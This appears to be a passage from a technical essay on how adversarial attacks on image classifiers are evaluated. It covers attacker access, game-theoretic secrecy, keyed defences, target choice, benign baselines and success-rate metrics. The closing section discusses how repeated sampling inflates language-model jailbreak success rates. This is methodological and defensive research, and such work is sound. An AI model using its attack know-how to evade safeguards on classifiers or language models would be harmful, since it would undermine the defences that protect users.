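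In the table, the attacker with labels beats the attacker with scores. An attacker who sees scores can also work out the labels, so the extra information cannot explain this result. The two attacks work under different limits, with MASSA restricting the straight-line distance between the images and Pixle restricting the number of pixels that change. The comparison also omits query counts, although the formal oracles track how many queries remain. These counts matter because an attack that needs a hundred queries is a much greater threat to a real service than one that needs a million.

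Comparing two versions of the same attack better shows how much access helps the attacker. The survey gives figures for four attacks on undefended ImageNet models, each with and without access to the target's parameters.

| Attack | With parameters | Without access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| BIA | 97.82% | 93.48% |
| ATA | 100% | 79.65% |
| LGV | 97.1% | 72.4% |
| SSAH | 98.56% | 19.14% |

All four do better with the parameters, by between 4 and 79 points. But for none of them does the survey list a target model on which researchers tried both versions. ATA, for instance, reached 100% on vision transformers, the kind of network it was designed to attack, and 79.65% on convolutional networks. Some of its 20-point gap may be due to the networks. (The survey's summary gives SSAH's rate with parameters as 95.56%, but the detailed comparison gives 98.56%, which is the figure that fits the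 performance score calculated from it.)

Such averages can be misleading, as the results on CIFAR-10 show. On defended models, the attack from *Adversarial Example Games*, which has no access to the target, had an average success rate of 42.52%. (The survey prints 47.52%, but the five rates it lists average 42.52%.) The best attack with full knowledge of the target's parameters averaged 42.13%. The averages are probably this close because the attacks were run on different models, so they don't show that knowing the parameters gives the attacker no advantage. Four of the five defended networks in the 42.52% average were trained on attack images made for other networks. The fifth was trained on attacks against itself, and the attack succeeded against it only 21.6% of the time. That network already mislabelled 12.9% of unaltered photographs.

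Fenaux and Kerschbaum also infer that access to the training data is critical for attackers who can't reach the target. Their best evidence is that BIA, using data from elsewhere, scored 47.19% on CIFAR-10, while two versions of the attack from *Adversarial Example Games* scored 87.0% with data from the same distribution and 92.62% with the training data. The inference is plausible, but BIA is a different algorithm, and its developers tested it on a custom model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum themselves treat BIA's result as unreliable.

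Models' errors on unaltered images make all of these figures harder to interpret. The undefended ImageNet models that BIA attacked mislabel about 25% of unaltered images, so an attacker who did nothing would appear to succeed about a quarter of the time. For MASSA and Pixle, the survey had to take the error rate on unaltered images from the papers on BIA and SSAH.

The survey gives good evidence that undefended models are easy to fool at every level of access, but it can't show how much each piece of information helps the attacker. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same attack on the same models under the same limit, removing one oracle at a time.

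### Who adapts to whom

In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game, the defender trains its model before the attacker acts. Moving second helps the attacker only if it can observe the trained model. An attacker who has the parameters or can send queries can adapt its attack to that model. An attacker with no access has to choose its attack without knowing what the defender did.

Game theorists classify games by what each player has seen. In a *simultaneous* game, neither player knows the other's choice when making its own. In a *leader-follower* (or Stackelberg) game, the leader commits to a choice and the follower responds to it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) treats attacks that use parameters or queries as leader-follower games with the defender as leader, and attacks through a surrogate as simultaneous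 games.

The defender can also move second, which gives it a large advantage. If the attack method ignores the defender's model, its images come from the fixed distribution that Gilmer and colleagues described, and the defender can train both a new model and a detector on samples from it. An experiment that tests a new detector only on existing attacks gives the defender this advantage, even if the researchers didn't intend it.

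The advantage disappears if the attack depends on the defender's parameters. Each time the defender retrains, the attack produces different images, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors this way, with attacks that took the detectors into account. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules about who moves first might have prevented this cycle of claims and refutations.

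Most papers on defences against small perturbations say that the defender goes first and must withstand every attack that could follow. The defender's task is easier in some real systems. If an operator can update a filter whenever a new attack appears, the game repeats and each side can respond to the other. Researchers call such a defender *reactive*, and one who must anticipate attacks *proactive*. A defence that works for a reactive defender may be useless in a product that its maker can't update.

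### An attack on a whole class of models

An attacker who can't observe the target can still plan for the worst case. *Adversarial Example Games* turns this idea into a method. The attacker knows a class F of models that contains the target, such as all networks with a certain architecture. It also has data similar to the target's training data, but it can't send queries. It trains a generator *g*, a network that alters images, against a classifier *f* from the class:

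max_g min_f E[ L(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ]

Here *x* is an image with correct label *y*, and *z* is random noise that lets the generator *g* alter the same image in different ways. The generator may change each pixel value by at most ε. It is trained to raise the average loss L, while the classifier is trained to label the altered images correctly.

Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the attacker plans as if the defender would see the attack and respond with the best model in F. The average loss that *g* causes against that model is the least it causes against any model in F, including the target.

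The smaller F is, the more the attacker knows. If F contains only the target, the problem becomes an ordinary white-box attack. As F grows, the loss the attacker can guarantee stays the same or falls, because the larger class may contain a model that is more robust to the attack. This agrees with the rule that a shorter list of possible architectures dominates a longer one.

With linear classifiers, the best attack has a simple form. Suppose there are two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and the classifier picks a class by the sign of *w* · *x*, where *w* is a list of weights. If *w*\* is the best classifier's list of weights and none of them is zero, the best generator moves every input to

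x′ = x − y · ε · sign(w\*)

For example, let *w*\* be (2, −1) and ε be 0.1. An input (1, 1) in class 1 moves to (0.9, 1.1), and its score *w*\* · *x* falls from 1 to 0.7. Every other input in class 1 shifts in the same way, and every input in class −1 shifts in the opposite direction. The attack therefore moves both class averages towards the boundary between the classes.

*Adversarial Example Games* proves that the result of this game, unlike that of many others, is the same whichever player moves first, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped. The proof requires a convex loss, a convex measure of distance, a generator of unlimited flexibility, and a convex class F, meaning that the average of any two classifiers in F is also in F. Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't satisfy the last condition. There is also no proof that the usual training method finds the best generator when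 both players are neural networks.

The guarantee also covers average loss, not the number of errors, so it still takes experiments to show how often the method succeeds. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/256 and ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it fooled VGG-16 networks 93.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the best competing method. Against the defended network that was hardest to fool, the rates were 21.6% and 17.2%.

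In these experiments the classifier *f* also had to perform well on unaltered images. The real targets were trained on ordinary images, and the attack was strongest when the attacker took this into account. In the practical version, the attacker therefore prepares for a defender that resembles the models people actually train, rather than the best possible defender in F. This is a reasonable choice, but it weakens the link with the worst-case guarantee.

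### Hiding whether the model is defended

An attacker with a surrogate also has to guess whether the defender has protected the target. Fenaux and colleagues measured how much this guess matters, using nine attacks and 181 models, 18 of them as surrogates and the rest as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

Attackers usually did better when the surrogate matched the target, with both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, for example, defended models mislabelled 12.28% of unaltered photographs. The attack VNI-FGSM, a variant of the fast gradient sign method designed to transfer between models, raised this to 29.47% with a defended surrogate but only 15.68% with an undefended one. Against undefended targets, the error rate was 85.55% with an undefended surrogate and 29.82% with a defended one.

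According to Fenaux and colleagues, existing benchmarks for attacks that use surrogate models included only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. Whether the surrogate had a defence mattered much more than how strong that defence was. In a further test with ten defended surrogates, a surrogate's robustness did not correlate strongly with how well its attack images transferred to other defended models.

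To study the value of secrecy, Fenaux and colleagues set up a game in which the attacker picks a defended or undefended surrogate model and the defender picks a defended or undefended target model. When the attacker uses VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target mislabels the following percentages of images.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

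The attacker wants a high number and the defender wants a low one, and no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always defends, the attacker should use a defended surrogate and get 36.41. The defender would then lower the number to 34.84 by leaving the model undefended. The attacker would respond by switching to an undefended surrogate, raising the number to 58.16, and the defender would go back to defending.

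The defender can get out of this circle by choosing at random. Let *p* be the probability that it leaves the model undefended. The best *p* makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p)

This simplifies to 29.72*p* = 6.40, so *p* is 0.2153 and both sides equal 36.07. The defender should therefore leave the model undefended 21.53% of the time, and the target will mislabel 36.07% of images. By a similar calculation, the attacker should use an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

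Fenaux and colleagues compare this with a leader-follower game in which the defender must reveal its choice. The defender then does best by always defending the model, and the attacker responds with a defended surrogate and gets 36.41. Disclosure leaves the defender 0.34 percentage points worse off. It hurt the defender in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. They conclude that transparency can conflict with security.

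### What disclosure costs

That conclusion depends on what the defender discloses. In the leader-follower game, the defender can commit only to one kind of model, not to a random choice with stated probabilities. If it could publish the probability *p* = 21.53% and keep the outcome of the draw secret, an attacker who read the announcement would find that both surrogates give 36.07, because the defender chose *p* to make them equal, so the announcement wouldn't hurt the defender. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the same is true of announcing optimal probabilities in any finite zero-sum game.

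If the defender revealed the outcome of the draw, the attacker would match its surrogate to the target every time. It would get 58.16 in 21.53% of cases and 36.41 in the rest, an average of 41.09. That is 5.02 points worse for the defender than keeping the draw secret. It is also worse than always defending, so a defender who can't keep the outcome secret should not randomise.

The study measures how much revealing a model's current state weakens its defence. This is a realistic concern, since a company reveals that state when it says "our model has adversarial training". But the result gives no reason to hide the general policy, the list of defences in use, or the probability of using each one.

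The 0.34-point difference is also small. It amounts to 17 of the 5,000 ImageNet images in the test, and the published figures have no margins of error.

Most of the benefit of secrecy in these games comes from accuracy on unaltered images. Undefended ImageNet models mislabel 24.22% of these images, and defended models mislabel 28.34%. An undefended target's error rate is therefore about four points lower before any attack, and it keeps some of that advantage when the attacker uses a defended surrogate. Counting only the errors that the attack adds changes the table.

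| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Defended surrogate | 10.62 | 8.07 |

Now the defended target is better whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender should always defend, and disclosure does not hurt the defender. Recalculating all 18 games this way leaves only four in which disclosure hurts the defender, by at most 0.27 points.

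A defender has good reason to count errors on ordinary inputs as well as those caused by attacks. Secrecy lets such a defender use the more accurate model some of the time without the attacker exploiting it. This benefit is real, but it supports a narrower claim than that hiding a defence makes it stronger.

The game also assumes that the attacker attacks only once, without having tested the target. A service that draws one model and keeps it for months gives attackers time to submit images and work out which kind it is. Drawing a new model for each input would avoid this, but the service would have to maintain both kinds.

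### Publishing the method and hiding the key

Kerckhoffs's principle is a nineteenth-century rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. A defender who chooses at random and publishes the probabilities but keeps the actual draw secret is following this rule, with the draw as the key.

It is a very weak key, though, because an attacker who always assumes the model is defended will be right 78% of the time. A cipher's key has far too many possible values to guess, and its owner can replace it if it leaks. Several researchers have therefore tried to give classifiers a key more like a cipher's.

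*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed a defence that scrambles each image before it reaches the classifier. A secret key determines a fixed random rearrangement of the pixels, and the defender trains the classifier on images rearranged in the same way. The 28-by-28-pixel images in the experiments have about 10^1930 possible rearrangements, so an attacker can't try them all.

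Taran and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole design, has the training and test data, and can see the classifier's label for any input. The attacker doesn't know the secret key used to scramble the image and can't see the scrambled image. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms, the attacker knows the defence method but not its settings. Taran and colleagues reported that the defence was effective against the fast gradient sign method and a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner on two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small pictures of clothing.

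An attacker who saw the scrambled images could easily work out the secret key, or could train a smooth imitation of the scrambling step and compute gradients through it. The classifier therefore has to run on a protected server or chip. Each system should also have its own key, so that a leak from one self-driving car, for example, does not expose the others. This requires training a separate classifier for every car.

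Taran and colleagues also argue that no algorithm is secure without a secret, and that defences against white-box attackers will therefore rarely be practical. The survey's figures suggest that this is too strong, because a defence without a secret can make attacks much less successful even if it is far from secure. The best attackers with access to all the parameters caused errors on 42.13% of images on defended CIFAR-10 models, compared with 99.96% for one such attack on an undefended model.

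A large number of possible keys does not show that a defence is secure either. A brute-force attack on a cipher must find the one correct key, but an attack on a classifier only needs an image that the classifier gets wrong, and the attacker may be able to find one without learning the key. For example, the attacker could choose its own rearrangement, train a surrogate on it and hope that an attack on the surrogate also fools the defended classifier. How well a keyed defence works therefore depends on how well it resists attackers who know that it uses a key and plan around it.

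Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested such attackers in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. Their defence is a detector with one secret bit for each number in the image. It scales each number up to an integer and rounds it to a neighbouring prime, down if the bit is 0 and up if it is 1. For example, a brightness of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours in a neural network's features. An attack tends to move an image towards the wrong class in the network's features but not among the rounded images, and the detector looks for this mismatch.

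The detector classified images as clean or adversarial with 95% to 98% accuracy on 12 of the 13 attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Accuracy fell to 85.7% on the other attack, blurring, because blurring distorts both spaces in a similar way.

Kaul and colleagues then let the attacker adapt. It knew the detector's design but not the secret bits, so it treated the bits as random and searched for changes that would keep the mismatch small on average. The detector's error rate rose from a few per cent to between 10% and 16% across three datasets.

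The detector remained useful against this attacker, but the attacker still made progress without the key. The defence's designers also built the adaptive attacks, and the history of broken detectors suggests that independent attackers would do better. Both adaptive attacks were run without the key, so the results don't show how much of the remaining accuracy is due to secrecy. Running the same attacks with the secret bits revealed would show this, since a larger drop in accuracy would mean that the detector depends more on secrecy.

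## When the attacker has succeeded: untargeted and targeted goals

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game ends by comparing the model's answer *r* with a label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker scores 1 if *r* differs from the correct label *y*, and 0 otherwise. In a targeted attack, it scores 1 only if *r* equals a target label *y*_t. The target label must be wrong, and the attacker has it before the attack starts.

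If the distinguisher D flags the image, the defender's answer is empty and the attacker scores 0 in both untargeted and targeted attacks. The game needs a separate rule for this case because an empty answer differs from *y*, so the untargeted rule alone would count a flagged image as a win for the attacker.

Suppose the attacker submits an altered photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the target label is "deer".

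| Defender's answer | Untargeted score | Score with target "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| "frog" | 0 | 0 |
| "deer" | 1 | 1 |
| "cat", or any of the seven other labels | 1 | 0 |
| empty, because D flagged the image | 0 | 0 |

Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so on a given set of submitted images the targeted rate can't be higher than the untargeted rate. With only two classes, the rates are equal because there is only one wrong label. For example, a malware filter can misclassify a malicious program only as harmless.

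An untargeted attack can miss errors that a targeted attack finds. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong label in turn and keeping the closest result. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives examples of ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, failed both with and without a target, although a targeted attack on a different label worked. AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong labels in which the model has most confidence. That covers every wrong label in CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999. In two of the examples, the labels that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by the model's confidence.

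### Easy and hard targets

A targeted success rate means little unless the experimenter also says how the targets were chosen. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three methods: drawing the target at random from the wrong labels, attacking every wrong label and reporting the easiest, and attacking every wrong label and reporting the hardest. They tested several attacks with all three methods on 1,000 images from each of two ten-class datasets.

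| Attack | Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | handwritten digits | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Fast gradient sign | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ₂ attack | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the same attack on the same model could therefore have a reported success rate of 99%, 51% or 1%.

Some targets are harder to reach than others, even for a strong attack. The last row doesn't show this because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change had to be, but the distances do. Their ℓ₂ attack moved a CIFAR-10 image by 0.17 on average for the easiest target, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. With a limit on the distance, harder targets would have lower success rates. On ImageNet, their attack that minimises the number of changed pixels also always succeeded, but it needed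 an average of 48 pixels to cause any error, 410 to reach a random target and 5,200 to reach the least likely label.

Difficulty also depends on the pair of classes. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) reports an attack on 1,135 images of the digit 1. The attack made the model classify 97% of them as an 8 and 85.6% as a 2, but only 3% as a 6 and 0.1% as a 0. The average over these four targets is 46.4%. If success meant reaching any one of the four targets, the attacker would succeed on at least 97% of the images. If it meant being able to reach all four, the attacker would succeed on at most 0.1%. Direction also matters, since the attack made the model classify a 9 as a 7 in 94.4% of cases, but a 7 as a 9 in only 20.8%.

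Random targets add noise to a comparison. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) points out that a model is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane, and finds that random targets make the success rates of surrogate attacks vary considerably. Two research groups can avoid this noise by using the same published list of images and targets.

Papers also define the "easiest" and "hardest" targets differently. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) defines the easiest target as the label with the second-highest confidence before the attack, and the hardest as the label with the lowest. Its attack, which combines several surrogates with a few queries to the target model, succeeded on all 100 images with the easiest target and on 97 with the hardest. A difference of three images is too small to show a real difference in success rate, but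 the average number of queries rose from 1.02 to 2.20. Confidence is only a guess at difficulty, as the labels ranked 18th and 52nd show. Carlini and Wagner instead define difficulty by the outcome of the attacks.

Another way to compare the two goals is to fix the success rate and measure how much the image has to change. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, did this at a success rate of 90%, using the same pictures at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Targeted attacks consistently needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the gap shrank as the resolution rose. Untargeted attacks also needed smaller changes at higher resolutions. For the most robust models trained on food photographs, the mean squared change needed fell to about a sixth of its value at the lowest resolution. The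 gap measured on small pictures may therefore overstate the gap on large ones.

### Forging any message and forging a chosen one

Goldwasser and colleagues grade attacks on signature schemes by what the attacker achieves. From the most to the least severe, the grades are:

- a *total break*, in which the attacker computes the secret key
- *universal forgery*, in which it finds an efficient way to sign any message
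- *selective forgery*, in which it signs one particular message chosen in advance
- *existential forgery*, in which it signs at least one message but may have no control over which.

Existential forgery is very easy in a scheme like plain RSA. An attacker who has seen no signatures can pick a random number as the signature and use the public key to compute the message it signs. With the toy key from earlier, modulus 33 and exponent 3, an attacker who picks 5 gets a cube of 125, which leaves remainder 26 when divided by 33, so 5 is a valid signature on the message 26. To sign a message chosen in advance, the attacker would have to find a number whose cube leaves that message as the remainder, which is believed to be infeasible for a modulus of realistic size.

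An untargeted attack resembles existential forgery because any success counts, and a targeted attack resembles selective forgery because the attacker must achieve something fixed in advance. In both settings, the attack that accepts any success is easier, and a system that withstands it also withstands the harder one. A defender would therefore like to rule out existential forgery or untargeted errors.

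The parallel is loose, however, because the two attackers choose different things. A forger chooses the message, which is an input to the signature check, and succeeds only if the check returns "valid". A targeted attacker chooses the classifier's output. In a grounded attack, the attacker doesn't choose the starting image, even if the attack is untargeted. An untargeted attack can also hit a particular label by luck, because a classifier with ten classes has only nine wrong labels, whereas a forger has a huge number of possible messages.

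The upper grades fit attacks on classifiers even less well. A total break is the worst outcome for a signature scheme, but a white-box attacker on a classifier has the model's parameters from the start. Carlini and Wagner's attacks come close to universal forgery, since they reached every target label on every image tried, but they also required the model's parameters.

The most important difference for scoring is that a forger gets no credit for a signature the real signer supplied, while Fenaux and Kerschbaum's winning rules have no equivalent condition. An attacker can therefore win by submitting an unaltered photograph that the model already mislabels.

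### Free wins and the benign baseline

The *expected success rate* is the probability that the game returns 1. Experimenters estimate it by playing the game on many images and dividing the number of wins by the number of games. Most attack papers call this estimate the attack success rate.

Images that the model mislabels even without an attack can make up much of this rate. Among the defended ImageNet models in the survey, ACG, an attack that uses the model's parameters, had its highest success rate (74.34%) against a ResNet-18 network. That network mislabels 47.08% of unaltered photographs, so an attacker who altered nothing would have had a success rate almost two-thirds as high as ACG's.

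Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore define a second game in which the defender receives benign images instead of adversarial ones. The attacker's probability of winning this game is the *benign baseline*. For an untargeted attack on a model without a detector, the baseline is the model's error rate on unaltered images. With a detector it can be lower, because a flagged image scores 0. For example, if the model mislabels 20% of benign images and the detector flags 10% of them regardless of the model's answer, the baseline is 18%.

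Cryptographers score an attacker by subtracting the success rate of a trivial attack from the attacker's own success rate. This baseline is 0 in the forgery game and 1/2 in the guessing game, whatever the scheme. For a classifier, it depends on the model and the test images, so experimenters have to measure it each time.

### The relative performance score

Fenaux and Kerschbaum combine the two rates in the *relative performance score*. If *a* is the expected success rate and *b* is the benign baseline, then

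score = a² − b²

For BIA against an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the survey reports *a* = 95.56% and *b* = 24.39%. The squares are 0.9132 and 0.0595, so the score is 0.854. For SSAH against a defended WideResNet on CIFAR-10, *a* is 21.32% and *b* is 15.08%. The squares are 0.0455 and 0.0227, so the score is 0.023. Most of SSAH's 21% success rate comes from mistakes the model would have made anyway.

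The score is 0 if the attack does only as well as unaltered images, negative if it does worse, and always between −1 and 1. The plain difference *a* − *b* also has these properties, so they don't explain why the score uses squares. Fenaux and Kerschbaum say only that they believe their score reflects the trade-offs in attack and defence more fairly than a shifted success rate would.

The score, *a*² − *b*², can be interpreted in terms of two photographs drawn independently. The attacker wins on both with probability *a*², and would win on both without altering them with probability *b*². It is hard to see why an attacker or a defender would care about pairs of photographs rather than single ones.

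The effect of squaring is clearer after factoring:

a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b)

The score is the difference between the two error rates multiplied by their sum. Raising the error rate from 60% to 80% gives 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, while raising it from 10% to 30% gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Both attacks cause 20 more errors per 100 images, but the first scores three and a half times as much because its target was already worse. Fenaux and Kerschbaum introduced the score because the success rate favours attacks on models that already perform poorly. Their score does fall as the baseline error rate rises if the success rate is fixed, but it rises with the baseline if the number of added errors is fixed, so it brings back some of the problem it was meant to solve.

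Squaring also favours uneven attacks, because the survey scores an attack on each model separately and then averages the scores. The average of several numbers' squares is larger than the square of their average unless the numbers are all equal. LGV succeeded against three undefended ImageNet models 89.6%, 82.2% and 45.4% of the time, an average of 72.4%, and its average score was 0.497. An attack that succeeded 72.4% of the time against each of these models would have scored 0.460, although someone worried about an unknown target might well prefer it.

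### Plain difference and room left

The plain difference *a* − *b* follows the cryptographic definition of advantage as the probability of winning minus the probability of winning trivially. The defender can interpret it directly, since a difference of 0.2 means the attacker wins 20 more games in every 100. Its weakness is that the largest possible difference depends on the model. If the baseline is 60%, even a perfect attack can add only 40 percentage points.

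This gives some support to the idea behind the squared score. The attack that went from 60% to 80% fooled the model on half of the images it had been getting right, while the one that went from 10% to 30% did so on only 22% of them. Dividing the difference by the room left measures this directly:

(a − b) / (1 − b)

The result is 0.50 for the first attack and 0.22 for the second. Any perfect attack scores 1, provided the model gets at least one unaltered image right.

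Many experimenters already use this measure in another form. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the images that the model gets right, and define the success rate as the share of these that it then gets wrong. Suppose the model gets 800 of 1,000 images right and the attack fools it on 400 of those. The success rate is 400/800, or 50%. Over all 1,000 images, *b* is 20% and *a* is 60%, because the 200 original errors are added to the 400 new ones, so the formula gives 0.4/0.8, also 50%.

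The two calculations can differ if the experimenter attacks every image, because an alteration sometimes corrects a mistake. If the attack also corrected 50 of the 200 original errors, *a* would fall to 55% and the formula would give 0.35/0.8, or about 44%, even though the attack still broke 50% of the correctly labelled images.

The measures conflict on real data. The next table applies all three to ACG's results on five defended ImageNet models. The models marked A, B and C have the same architecture but come from different training runs.

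| Defended model | Baseline *b* | Success rate *a* | *a* − *b* | *a*² − *b*² | Share of room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.08% | 74.34% | 0.273 | 0.331 | 0.515 |
| ResNet-50 A | 44.38% | 73.00% | 0.286 | 0.336 | 0.515 |
| ResNet-50 B | 37.44% | 69.58% | 0.321 | 0.344 | 0.514 |
| ResNet-50 C | 35.98% | 64.70% | 0.287 | 0.289 | 0.449 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 31.54% | 60.90% | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.429 |

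Measured by the plain difference, the attack did more damage to the WideResNet than to the ResNet-18. On the other two measures, that order is reversed and the WideResNet is the most robust of the five models. The first three models are nearly tied on share of room left, because the attack broke just over half of the correct answers on each.

The squared score can also rank attacks differently from the share of room left. An attack that fools a model on exactly half of the images it gets right scores 0.25 against a perfect model, 0.33 against a model that starts with one-third of its answers wrong, and 0.17 against one that starts with 80% wrong. The score rises and then falls as the model's starting error rate increases, even though the attack fools the same share of correctly classified images each time.

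The share of room left is therefore the better measure for comparing attacks, while the plain difference is better for describing the damage to a service. However, the share becomes unstable if the model gets few images right, and with two different models it compares attacks on different sets of images. A weak model probably gets only the easier images right, so breaking half of its correct answers may not be the same achievement as breaking half of a strong model's. If a paper gives both *a* and *b* for each model, readers can calculate either measure.

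### The baseline for a targeted attack

Fenaux and Kerschbaum evaluate only untargeted attacks, so they don't calculate a baseline for targeted ones, but their second game defines it as the rate at which the model gives unaltered images the target label. This rate is usually much lower than the error rate.

With ten classes and a target drawn at random from the nine wrong labels, the baseline is one-ninth of the error rate. This is because a correct answer never matches the target, while a wrong answer matches exactly one of the nine possible targets. The WideResNet on CIFAR-10 that mislabels 15.08% of images therefore has a targeted baseline of 1.68%. Each ImageNet image has 999 wrong labels, so models that mislabel about 25% of images have a baseline of roughly 0.025%.

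Using the wrong baseline can make a successful attack look like a failure. If a targeted attack on that WideResNet worked 10% of the time, subtracting the error rate of 15.08% would give a negative score. Subtracting the correct baseline gives a gain of 8.3 points.

Other ways of choosing the target give other baselines. If the experimenter reports the easiest target for each image, the baseline is the model's full error rate, because the easiest target for a mislabelled image is the label the model already gives it. Carlini and Wagner noted that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, the easiest-target attack needs no change in 20% of cases. They avoided this on ImageNet by using only images that the model initially classified correctly. If the experimenter reports the hardest target, the baseline is zero whenever there are at least two wrong labels, because the model gives each image only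 one label.

If all images have the same target, the baseline depends on how often the model mislabels other images as that target. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 of them frogs, and the model labels 30 of the other 900 "frog". The baseline for the target "frog" is 30/900, or 3.3%, whatever the overall error rate. In this case, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave out images that belong to the target class and images that the model already assigns to it. In the example, this would leave 870 photographs and a baseline of zero. Images that the model mislabels as something other than the target stay in, since the attacker still has to make the model label them as the target.

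### Several tries at one input

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's attacker sends the defender one image per game. If it may send *k* images and needs only one success, it is playing an easier game. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently succeeds with probability *p* = 20%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20% with one try, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Allowing ten tries instead of one therefore more than quadruples the reported success rate, even though the attack itself has not improved.

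A classifier without randomness gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, so each new try needs a new image, for instance one made from a different random starting point or for another target. If the defence adds random noise to its input, as in Sharad and colleagues' study, an image that failed once can succeed on a later try. Gilmer and colleagues' drawn-line attack also depends on repetition. It needed a median of six tries, meaning that it fooled the model on about half of the digits within six tries and on fewer with one.

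*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which studies attacks on language models, warns that the formula can't be applied to an average success rate. Suppose the average success rate on 100 inputs is 20%. If each input has a 20% chance per try, ten tries will succeed on about 89 inputs. If the attack always succeeds on 20 of the inputs and never on the other 80, ten tries will succeed on 20. Other patterns with the same average give results between 20 and about 89, so a reader can't convert a one-try rate into a ten-try rate without knowing how success varies between inputs.

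Experimenters can also require an attack input to succeed every time it is tested. *The Great Pretender* (2026) retests each successful input and finds that the reported success rate can drop sharply as the number of repeat tests rises from one to ten, because some inputs passed the first test by chance. An input that works 80% of the time will pass all ten tests only 11% of the time.

Counting an attack as successful on an input if any of several attacks succeeds can raise the success rate, much as giving one attack several tries does. If one attack fools a model on 60 images out of 100 and another on 50, the combined success rate is between 60% and 100%, depending on how much the two sets overlap. Trying nine targets, as AutoAttack does, has the same effect, and so does reporting the easiest target.

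Whether it is fair to combine attacks depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. It makes sense when testing a defence. *Digital Signatures*, a set of course notes, defines the advantage against a signature scheme as the highest success probability any adversary can achieve within fixed limits on running time, number of queries and total query length. An attacker who has a classifier's parameters can run every attack in private, see which result works and submit only that one, so the combination is a single attack that uses more computation.

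An attacker without access to the target doesn't know which of its images will work. If the experimenter tries all of them on the target and counts the best, the result depends on information the attacker never had. The reported rate is then for a game in which the attacker may submit several images or query the target. To stay within the one-submission game, the experimenter would have to choose the image using only the surrogate.

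### Comparing success rates across studies

Recent work on whether success rates can be compared is mostly about language models, where an attack tries to get an answer that the model should refuse to give, but its statistical arguments also apply to classifiers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that two success rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are of the same kind, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its probability.

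Their main example of a failure of the first condition is a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The researchers generated 392 answers to each request with their own attack and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, but generated only one answer with the rival. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. A larger sample or a significance test would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers measure different things even if both are accurate.

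They then tested how much of the original result came from the number of tries. For each of 100 requests, they generated 49 answers at each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The success rate was about 20% in nearly all settings when they counted one answer per request, but it rose with randomness when they counted the best of 49. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but it gave many requests that had almost never succeeded a small chance, and over 49 tries those small chances produced successes.

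A trivial baseline should get as many tries as the attack it is compared with. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues submitted each unaltered request 50 times, in a very random setting, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same model reported a rate of 88% for its best specialised attack. The two studies used different judges of success, so the five-point gap is not exact, but repetition may account for most of the 88%. For a classifier, the matching test would submit as many randomly altered images as the attack does, within the same limit. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's baseline of unaltered images doesn't include this, so it can make an attack with many tries look more skilful than it is.

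The second condition, valid measurement, fails if the judge of success makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate. Suppose the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly accepts a share *f* of failures. The expected reported rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

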